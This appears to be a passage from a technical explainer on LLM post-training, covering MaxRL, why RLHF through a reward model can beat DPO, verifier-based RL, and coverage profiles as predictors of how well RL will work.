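$$\nabla \log p(x) = \frac{1}{p(x)}\, \nabla p(x)$$

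Raising one prompt's success rate $p$ from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the average of $p$ by the same amount as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.51, but it raises the average of $\log p$ about 35 times as much.

This is the likelihood that the model's output is correct, not the likelihood of a teacher's text. $p(x)$ is the total probability of all outputs the checker accepts, whatever their wording or reasoning. In the four-answer example, $\log p$ is log 0.50, and moving probability from B to D doesn't change it. MaxRL needs a checker but no example solutions. The two likelihoods are equal only when there is a single acceptable output, such as the one correct label for an image.

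The method is closely related to filtered SFT. Since $\nabla p$ is the sum of $\pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ over all right outputs, dividing by $p$ gives

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \,\big|\, y \text{ is right}\big]$$

This is the SFT gradient on the current student's own right answers. To estimate it, MaxRL samples $N$ outputs, adds up the gradients of the $K$ right ones, and divides by $K$ instead of $N$. From the starting model in the example, the expected push with many samples is −0.50 for A, +0.30 for B, +0.15 for C and +0.05 for D. These values are twice those of the policy gradient, so the direction for a single prompt is the same, and B still gets a larger push than D. MaxRL does change how much influence each prompt has.

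With a limited number of samples, some prompts produce no right answer and no gradient, so the estimate can't match $\nabla \log p$ exactly. To find what it does match, we can expand the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail, or 1 minus pass@$k$. Ordinary RL keeps only the first term. The paper proves that the estimate with $N$ samples is correct on average for the first $N$ terms. More samples therefore change the objective, while in ordinary RL they only reduce noise. The table shows how much weight several methods give to a prompt's $\nabla p$.

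| Success rate | Ordinary RL | GRPO | MaxRL, 16 samples | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it also emphasizes hard prompts, but it gives the same extra weight to prompts that the student almost always gets right. The paper suggests that this may contribute to GRPO's loss of pass@$k$.

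On ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, the full log-likelihood is ordinary cross-entropy, so the researchers could compare MaxRL with the objective it approximates. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate.

A small transformer was then trained to solve mazes on a million different examples. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed an improved form of REINFORCE with 128, and MaxRL with 16 outperformed GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2 trained for up to 50 passes over the same problems. GRPO reached its best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL was slower but overtook GRPO after about 30 passes and continued to improve.

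In the largest test, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and its pass@$k$ was higher than the starting model's in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same coverage.

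Dividing by a probability helps here, even though DFT improves results in mathematics by canceling a similar factor, because the two probabilities measure different things. A demonstrated token can have a low probability merely because the student would have chosen another good wording, so a strong push toward it may teach nothing useful. A low $p(x)$ means that the student rarely solves the problem in any way.

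MaxRL's emphasis on hard prompts is a weakness when the checker is unreliable. If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a good student will rarely match it, and MaxRL will heavily weight the few outputs that do. The method also assumes right-or-wrong rewards and fresh samples from the current student.

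## Why training through a reward can beat direct likelihood training

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of outputs and then run RL against it. They could instead train the policy on those choices directly. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why the two-stage method usually works better, even though it seems to add no information.

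Their puzzle rests on the data processing inequality, by which no computation on data can add information about where the data came from. If 1,000 comparisons don't show whether people prefer short or long summaries, a reward model fitted to them can't show it either. RL collects no new human choices, because the reward model scores every output. Developers also fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, so training through a reward starts from the same principle and the same data as direct likelihood training.

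### Two ways to use a comparison

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If B has a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0, people choose B 73% of the time. To fit a reward model, we choose $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is logistic regression on pairs.

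Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for both outputs, so it drops out of the difference. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum raised B from 0.30 to 0.53 and lowered A from 0.50 to 0.12. Half the logarithm of each ratio is 0.28 for B and −0.72 for A, and the difference recovers the reward gap of 1. DPO therefore puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. For a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, the loss is

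$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

Standard DPO is offline, meaning it trains on a fixed set of pairs. Online DPO uses the same loss, but the current policy generates new outputs and a reward model ranks them to form the pairs.

### When the two routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward model, $r(y) = \log \pi(y)$. Suppose the available reward models are exactly those that some available policy defines. Then fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly are the same optimization problem, and the best reward is $\log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training finds. If the RL stage maximizes this reward plus an entropy bonus, its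 objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \hat\pi(y)] + H(\pi) = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

The RL objective is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, so RL returns the policy that direct training would have found. This result combines the invariance of maximum likelihood with the reverse KL form of RL.

For example, suppose there are two answers and people prefer B to A 80% of the time. The fitted rewards differ by log 4, so the RL optimum makes B four times as probable as A, giving B a probability of 0.80 and A 0.20. Direct training sets $\sigma(\log \pi(B) - \log \pi(A))$ to 0.80. With only two answers, this expression equals $\pi(B)$, so direct training gives the same probabilities.

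When a reference model replaces the entropy bonus, the two-stage route gives the same policy as DPO under the further assumption that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies for the DPO loss, both with and without the reference model. This assumption is needed because the optimal policy comes from multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponential of the reward, and a limited class may not contain the result.

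A related theorem shows that self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) with a linear loss has the same average gradient as SFT. SPIN treats a teacher's demonstration as the preferred output and one of the student's own samples as the rejected one. With a linear loss, the gradient raises the log-probability of the demonstration and lowers that of the sample. The average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the student's own samples is zero, so the samples only add noise to the SFT gradient. This result holds for any model class, but it doesn't cover the logistic loss of DPO, which weights each pair by how well the student already separates it, so the samples' contribution no longer averages to zero.

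*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the case where data is unlimited but the model classes are too restricted. It measures performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | Two-stage route at least as good | Depends on the classes |

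When only the policy class is limited, the two-stage route learns the correct reward and then finds the best available policy for it. DPO finds the policy whose probability ratios best explain the comparisons, which may not be the policy with the highest value. Online DPO can't always close this gap. When only the reward class is limited, the reward model loses information that DPO would keep. Using a small reward model to train a large policy is therefore risky in theory, although InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

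### The same data, used offline and online

To test whether the equivalence holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained open language models from the Pythia family to summarize forum posts. They first ran SFT on 117,000 examples. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with offline DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They turned another copy into a reward model by adding a single linear layer and training it on the same comparisons.

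For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a new training pair. The loss, the optimizer and the settings were the same as offline. The procedure was only partly online, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training. GPT-4o compared each model's summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. The win rates in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* are averages over three training runs:

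| Training | 1.4B parameters | 2.8B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO from the SFT model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With 600 posts, sampling error is about 2 percentage points, so the advantage of online training over one pass of offline DPO is probably real. The difference between the two online versions at 2.8 billion parameters may be due to chance. Online DPO from the SFT model took as many steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training steps don't explain the advantage. It doesn't seem to come from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences either, since online training on top of offline DPO also improved the regularized likelihood objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o.

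*Ultra-DPO* (2026) found a similar pattern on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. As offline DPO continued, its accuracy on held-out comparisons kept rising, while its win rate against the reference model peaked and then fell. With RL on a learned reward, reward and win rate rose together over the range tested. But offline DPO did better than RL when both policies stayed close to the reference model, so which method does better can depend on how far training goes.

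### Five explanations that fall short

One explanation is that a policy's own samples are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that these samples add no new information, because the reward model's labels for them come from the old comparisons. They add that someone with unlimited computation could find the best policy for a reward model without sampling. The samples are therefore unnecessary in principle, but they could still help a learner with limited computation.

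Other experiments suggest that on-policy data is not the only way to get the benefit. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) changed the training objectives to mimic how people misperceive probabilities. Their versions matched online training while using offline data, and ran up to six times faster. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites work in which collecting new pairs at intervals was much better than offline DPO and could beat fully online DPO.

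A second possibility is that offline DPO fails to hold the policy close to the reference model. The KL penalty depends on outputs that the policy produces, which a fixed dataset may not include. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they note that adding an explicit reverse KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it, and that some methods without a reference model perform well. They also note that their offline and online runs used the same regularizer. This is weaker evidence against a full explanation, because if the problem is missing outputs, the same regularizer should work better on online data, which contain the policy's own outputs.

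Perhaps online training is instead an easier optimization problem. Redundant data can make a solution easier to find, as extra filled-in cells make a Sudoku easier even when the original cells already determine the answer. The researchers tested this by adding the posts from the SFT dataset to online DPO, which nearly tripled the number of prompts. The win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

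Online DPO's advantage here did not depend on a wide range of data, though reward models might be better at learning from such data. The human comparisons covered outputs from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. With this dataset, offline DPO reached 56.8%, and online DPO on top of it reached 65.2%. The advantage may depend on varied data in other tasks. In a maze, for example, a reward model can learn what counts as success from a few successful routes, while a policy needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

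Finally, reward models may generalize better to new outputs. The researchers compared an ordinary reward model with two that use a policy's log-probabilities as the reward, one with a reference model, as in DPO, and one without. On held-out comparisons at 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary model had a validation likelihood of 0.593, against 0.567 without the reference model and 0.526 for DPO. The order was the same at 2.8 billion parameters and when each model picked the best of up to 25 new summaries. These results support the explanation, but they leave open why the ordinary reward model was already better on familiar kinds of data when all three learned from the same comparisons.

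### Judging may be easier to learn than producing

Swamy and colleagues favor a generation–verification gap as the explanation, meaning that recognizing a good output is simpler than producing one. In the earlier factoring example, checking that 3,233 is 53 × 61 takes one multiplication, while a policy given only 3,233 has to find the factors.

The same difference appears in the mathematics. With an entropy bonus, the best policy's score for a next token $a$ after a prefix $s$ is, up to a constant,

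$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,a} e^{r(y)}$$

A reward model scores one finished text, while a policy's next-token scores depend on the rewards of every possible way to finish the text. DPO fits these next-token scores directly, so it has to learn the harder function from the comparisons. The two-stage route uses the comparisons only to learn the reward, then uses computation, through RL, to work out what that reward implies for each token.

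The number of candidates can't explain the advantage when reward models and policies come from equally large classes. The hypothesis therefore also assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. If so, reward fitting will tend to find a simple reward and RL will return a policy that is optimal for it, so the two stages together search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the RL stage is exact and the restricted classes match, the result is the maximum likelihood policy within that smaller set. The theorem doesn't establish that real training restricts the search in this way.

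Shi and colleagues prove that learning a reward can take less data than DPO when the reward is simple. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to $d/n$, while a reward learner that exploits the sparsity can achieve about $k \log d / n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 92, compared with 10,000 for $d$. However, the reward learner needs a method that looks for sparse solutions, and a more practical method of this kind has a weaker guarantee, proportional to the square root of $k \log d / n$.

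For summarization, Swamy and colleagues found that reward models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were about equally good at choosing among a policy's samples, while larger policies wrote better summaries. This suggests that judging a summary requires a smaller network than writing one.

They then tried to remove the gap in two ways. First, they shortened the task to two-word summaries, so that producing an answer required little planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and also judged the results, this time on 6,000 posts. Online DPO raised the win rate from 21.9% to 23.2%, compared with 49.7% to 59.3% for full summaries. Most of the advantage disappeared, as the hypothesis predicts. But the explanation based on missing outputs also predicts a smaller advantage, because there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries and a fixed dataset covers them better.

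The other test made summaries harder to judge. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the models could not see. A perfect judge would need to know the reference for every post, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358. The offline model therefore still had room to improve, but the reward model didn't help. This result also fits the hypothesis, although an inaccurate reward model would guide RL poorly no matter how hard summaries are to produce.

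If the benefit comes from needing fewer comparisons, it should vanish with unlimited data. When the researchers varied the size of the preference dataset, the gap stayed roughly constant. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the best policy. That may be right, but the prediction remains untested. The experiments also cover only one kind of task, on models much smaller than current ones, and most of the win rates depend on GPT-4o.

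### Ranking well without producing well

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account. They agree that rewards based on a policy's probabilities tend to generalize worse than ordinary reward models, but they prove that a policy can rank outputs perfectly without learning to produce good ones.

This is because DPO's reward depends on the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives all right answers together a probability of one in a trillion. If training doubles the probability of each right answer and very slightly lowers all others, every right answer's reward is at least $\beta \log 2$ higher than every wrong answer's. The ranking is then perfect, but the policy still produces a right answer only twice in a trillion attempts.

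They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B to tell valid routes from invalid ones. The DPO-style reward was right on 99.3% of test pairs and the ordinary reward model on 98.0%. But the DPO-style model produced no valid routes, even for networks from its training data.

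Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of DPO-style rewards to their dependence on particular tokens. Raising the reward of one answer may not raise the reward of a paraphrase, and can lower it. In tests with six language models, ordinary reward models were more accurate on paraphrased and translated answers, but DPO-style rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

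These results undermine the claim that DPO ranks poorly because it has to learn to generate, but they don't show that good generation is easy to learn from comparisons. If anything, they give another reason to use RL, since a policy can fit every comparison and still rarely write a good answer. In *Ultra-DPO*, the win rate fell even as preference accuracy rose, which is consistent with this.

Part of the benefit of a reward model may also be available without RL. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) finds that explicit reward modeling accounts for a substantial part of the gap between offline and iterative methods. Its remedy is to train the policy on the probability that one output is preferred to another, such as 0.73, instead of only on which output won.

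The generation–verification gap also varies by subject. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap only within a certain range of exposure to the data. It also cites cases from other kinds of tasks where models are better at generating than at verifying.

### When the reward brings new information

The information argument does not apply when the reward comes from outside the training data. Suppose the comparisons in the four-answer example involve only A, B and C. A reward model can only estimate D's reward from its resemblance to the others, but a checker can test D and show that it is right. Likewise, running a test suite on a new program adds information that was not in the training data.

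Writing a checker can also be easier than writing solutions. *ReSyn* (2026) uses a language model to create training problems. The model can write a checker by stating the rules for a valid answer, without having to solve every problem correctly. In RL, validation accuracy rose faster when the reward came from these checkers than when it came from matching the model's own solutions.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of training in theory. A verifier-free method receives $n$ correct solutions from an expert, while a verifier-based method instead receives $n$ samples from the base model, each labeled for correctness. A solution can use up to $H$ tokens, and it earns 1 for every token from the point where it reaches the right answer. If $H$ is 1,000, a solution that reaches the answer after 200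 tokens earns about 800, and one that reaches it after 900 earns about 100.

Variation in these rewards makes imitation difficult. Suppose an expert uses the fast and the slow solution equally often, but the student uses the slow one 60% of the time. The student's expected reward is then about 70 points lower than the expert's. If the two solutions took 500 and 510 tokens, the same mistake would lower expected reward by 1 point.

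Setlur and colleagues call this variation heterogeneity. When it is proportional to $H$, any verifier-free method has a worst-case shortfall of at least about $H/\sqrt{n}$, while a simple verifier-based method has a shortfall of at most about $H/n$. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, these bounds are 100 and 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound for the verifier-based method requires "anti-concentration", meaning that the base model has a reasonable chance of sampling a solution clearly better than its own average.

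In their tests on MATH, a set of competition problems, the verifier-free method was SFT on sequences of wrong attempts followed by a right one. The verifier-based method was Best-of-N, which sampled several answers and used a trained verifier to choose one. Best-of-N used computation about eight times as efficiently as SFT did, and training data about six times as efficiently. It also beat s1, a model trained by SFT on Gemini's reasoning, when both generated the same number of tokens.

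SFT did better on problems where the base model's rewards varied little, in part because the verifier made mistakes. The large-scale tests measure the value of a verifier more than the value of RL, since Best-of-N doesn't update the policy. SFT on stitched-together attempts also isn't the strongest form of imitation. Setlur and colleagues did run RL on a smaller artificial task, where it beat SFT when solutions varied a lot and lost when they varied little.

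The comparison also counts an expert solution and a correctness label as one unit of data each, though one can cost far more to collect than the other. It is consistent with the finding of Zhang and colleagues that SFT can match an RL-trained teacher with far fewer samples than RL used, because SFT was trained on demonstrations from a teacher that had already learned from the reward.

A student model can sometimes learn more from a weaker model's judgments than from a stronger model's outputs. On every benchmark tested in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), RL with a 20-billion-parameter verifier beat SFT on a 120-billion-parameter model's outputs. SFT also made the student worse at mathematics, while RL did not.

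But a verifier adds little when demonstrations already teach almost everything it can reward. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial tasks about diagnosing failures in AI training runs, with a program to grade the answers. SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while a short run of GRPO from the base model reached only 0.314. In a longer run, 60 steps of GRPO after SFT added 0.22 percentage points on familiar kinds of tasks, which was not statistically significant, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones.

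Most of the remaining mistakes were the same in every sample, which probably left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

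## Why reward training depends on what likelihood training covered

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a prompt when all its sampled answers are wrong. A model that succeeds with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to succeed once.

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 99.998% |
| 10% | 10 | 81% |
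| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 0.0016% |

Long solutions can easily fall in the last row. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, its success rate is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million.

Pretraining and SFT determine the success rates RL starts from, but a low log loss doesn't guarantee that good outputs are common enough for RL to find them.

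### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that is closer to what RL needs. For a data distribution $P$, a trained model $\hat\pi$ and a factor $N$, the coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{P(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

The coverage profile is the probability that the model underrates an output drawn from the data by a factor of $N$ or more. Despite the name, a low value is good. Suppose a teacher gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and a student gives them 0.65, 0.34 and 0.01. The student underrates only C, by a factor of 10. Since the teacher answers C 10% of the time, the coverage profile is 0.10 for every $N$ up to 10 and zero for larger $N$.

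The forward KL is the average of the logarithm of the same ratio. It combines into one number how often the student assigns too little probability to outputs and by how much, while the coverage profile shows how often the student's probability is too low by more than a chosen factor.

That size matters for Best-of-N. Suppose the teacher is always right and the student gives each of the teacher's answers more than a tenth of the probability the teacher gives it. On every prompt, the student then gives right answers a total probability of more than 1/10, so 50 attempts all fail less than 0.6% of the time. More generally, if $\text{Cov}_M$ is at most 1/2 and Best-of-N draws at least $2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ outputs, its expected reward is below the teacher's by at most $\text{Cov}_M + \varepsilon$, for rewards between 0 and 1. With $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 93 outputs are enough. If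 only 10% of the teacher's answers are right, the target for Best-of-N can still be a right answer every time, but each gap in coverage can then lower its expected reward by ten times as much.

Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose the reward is 1 for outputs whose probability under the model is at most $1/(2N)$ of their probability under the teacher, and 0 otherwise. The model's total probability for the rewarded outputs is then at most $1/(2N)$ of the teacher's. Drawing $N$ outputs raises the chance of finding one at most $N$-fold, so the expected reward of Best-of-N is at most half the teacher's.

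With other rewards, a model can assign too little probability to the teacher's wording, and so have a poor coverage profile, but still succeed with Best-of-N because it reaches the same answers in its own words. For such tasks, Chen and colleagues suggest a version of the coverage profile that counts only final answers. They also acknowledge that the minimum conditions for RL, as opposed to Best-of-N, are still unclear.

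### Why KL gives only a loose bound

A low KL does imply good coverage, but the guarantee is weak. For $N$ above $e$,

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log N - 1}$$

A student whose loss is 0.001 per token above the teacher's entropy has a KL of 1 over 1,000 tokens. Guaranteeing a coverage profile of at most 0.05 then requires $\log N = 21$, so $N$ is about 1.3 billion. For 2,000 tokens, $N$ is about $6 \times 10^{17}$. KL alone can't give a much better bound, because some pairs of distributions nearly reach this one.

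The KL can also grow with output length even when the student's class contains the teacher. Chen and colleagues construct a class of models with a single adjustable parameter. For any method that selects a model from this class, there is a teacher in the class for which the KL is at least

$$\frac{H}{4n}$$

with probability at least 1/4, where $H$ is the number of tokens per output and $n$ the number of examples. With 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens each, that is 2.5.

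Missing mass causes this growth. Suppose one kind of prompt occurs with probability $1/n$. It is absent from the training file about 37% of the time, and the student may then predict badly at each of the $H$ tokens in the answer. This adds an amount proportional to $H/n$ to the KL but at most $1/n$ to the coverage profile, which counts each output once no matter how much the student underestimates its probability.

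### How maximum likelihood can cover well with an infinite KL

The simplest case is a coin that comes up heads 1% of the time. Fifty flips have a 61% chance of producing no heads, in which case the maximum likelihood estimate for heads is zero and the forward KL is infinite. But the coverage profile is only 0.01 for every $N$, because heads make up 1% of flips. With thousands of flips, the estimate is almost certainly more than half the true probability, so the coverage profile is zero for $N$ of 2 or more. The coverage profile is small in both cases because either the sample contains enough heads to estimate their probability, or heads are so rare that missing them adds little to it.

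The main theorem extends this to general models, assuming realizability. For a finite class $\Pi$ and $N$ of at least 8, the maximum likelihood policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constant factors,

$$\text{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n \log N} + \frac{\log m_N + \log(1/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $m_N$ is the number of representative policies needed if we treat two policies as alike whenever their probabilities for every output are within a factor of $N^c$ of each other, for a small constant $c$.

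The proof compares each candidate's likelihood with the teacher's. Take 10,000 training outputs, $N = 1{,}000$, and a candidate whose coverage profile is 0.05. The candidate will give about 500 of the outputs a probability at least 1,000 times lower than the teacher does. Each of these puts its log-likelihood at least 6.9 further below the teacher's, for a total of at least about 3,450. To be selected, the candidate would have to make up this loss on the other 9,500 outputs. Those also came from the teacher, so a candidate can fit them better than the teacher's own probabilities only by chance. Even the largest such gain among a million candidates is unlikely to exceed a few dozen, so maximum likelihood will not select this one.

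The second term in the bound allows for the chance that the file contains too few of the underrated outputs, just as 50 coin flips might happen to include no heads. The argument relies only on a minimum penalty for each underrated output in the file. The result is therefore no weaker if the penalties are far larger, or if the KL is infinite because the model gives zero probability to an output that the file lacks.

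Neither term explicitly includes output length, but this was also true of the earlier bound on Hellinger distance. With a million candidates and 10,000 outputs, the earlier bound implies that $\text{Cov}_{100}$ is below 0.005. The new theorem adds that coverage improves as $N$ grows. The improvement is slow, since raising $N$ from 10 to 1,000 only triples $\log N$, and the second term usually dominates for simple model classes.

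### When a better loss means worse coverage

Without realizability, maximum likelihood can select a model with gaps in its coverage even when another candidate has none. Chen and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with small transformers that learned to write paths through graphs. At some points on a path, the teacher chose between two open nodes, using one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. A feature of each graph indicated which rule applied, but that feature was too hard for the model to learn. The KL fell steadily during training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened, as the model gave up the rarer rule to fit the common one better.

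We can calculate the effect for two idealized students that can't distinguish the two kinds of graph. One follows each rule half the time, and the other follows the common rule 90% of the time.

| Student | KL | $\text{Cov}_5$ | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 50% | 99.6% |
| Common rule 90%, rare rule 10% | 0.33 | 0.10 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second student has a lower loss and does better in a single attempt, but the first is the better starting point for anyone who can sample eight answers and check them. In the experiment, KL and coverage predicted pass@N about equally well for small $N$, but coverage predicted it better for large $N$.

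A second experiment used paths with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate nodes. The model learned easy graphs, which made up 94% of the data, but could not learn a difficult rule that applied to another 5%. The final KL grew in proportion to the path length, while the coverage profile stayed the same.

One proposed remedy chooses among saved versions of a model (checkpoints) by a tournament instead of by loss. For each checkpoint and each rival, we compute the share of held-out examples to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability. The checkpoint with the smallest maximum share across its rivals wins. With $N = 3$, the tournament picks the first student in the table. The first student gives the rare rule's examples five times the probability that the second does, and the second never gives an example more than 1.8 times the probability that the first does. The method doesn't require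 the teacher to be in the class, and in the graph experiment it selected better checkpoints than KL did.

The other remedy changes the optimizer. The main theorem assumes that training finds the exact maximum, but for a simple class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can give a coverage profile that worsens in proportion to output length. On some prompts the gradient grows with length, which forces a small learning rate, and the model then learns slowly from other prompts. Gradient normalization divides each batch's gradient by its own size plus a constant, which removes the dependence on length. Chen and colleagues speculate, without proof, that Adam has a similar benefit because it also rescales gradients.

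### Predicting the result of RL from SFT

Developers often choose the SFT model with the best benchmark score and then start RL from it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO, using more than a million GPU hours. They measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Models with higher scores after SFT often had worse results after RL. Eight passes over the same examples gave a better SFT score than two, but a worse score after RL. Training on the shortest examples raised the SFT score quickly, but RL then improved the model less. SFT substantially improved Qwen3-4B-Base's score, but the score after RL declined as SFT continued. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

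Pass@64 was a better predictor of the score after RL, as the coverage argument implies. The table gives each predictor's rank correlation with that score, where 1 means the predictor ranked the models in exactly the right order.

| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama3-8B, one dataset | Mistral-Nemo-12B, one dataset | Llama3-8B, different datasets | Mistral-Nemo-12B, different datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
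| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on held-out examples | 0.94 | 0.90 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Log loss works well here when all the models were trained on the same dataset and the loss is measured on held-out examples. Models trained too many times on the same examples had rising held-out loss even as their benchmark scores improved. Loss is not comparable across datasets, because datasets differ in how hard they are to predict. Chen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Feng Chen, Raventos and others (2025) in which pass@N sometimes fell as cross-entropy improved, much as in the graph task. A lower loss is therefore useful evidence of a better starting point for RL, but checking pass@$k$ directly is safer when the budget allows.

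### Does RL go beyond the starting model?

If RL only raises the probability of solutions that the model already samples, the starting model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with RL solved more problems when the number of attempts per problem, $k$, was small, but their starting models caught up and overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

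A model given hundreds of attempts might reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the starting model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had a correct derivation. The results for programming showed the same pattern, and code that passes a set of tests is hard to produce by guessing.

Distillation had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every $k$. Likelihood training on a better teacher's outputs can therefore add coverage that RL on the student's own outputs did not.

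Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what current RL methods can achieve, but part of their evidence comes from only two problems. They compared the probabilities of 16 solutions to each problem to show that the starting model could have written the RL model's solutions. They also left open whether more RL training would eventually produce a model that outperforms the starting model.

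One reply is that their RL runs were too short. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model with RL directly after pretraining. Its pass@1024 rose early in training and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that the model first discovers solutions during RL and then learns to use them more reliably, so both sides could be right about different stages of training.

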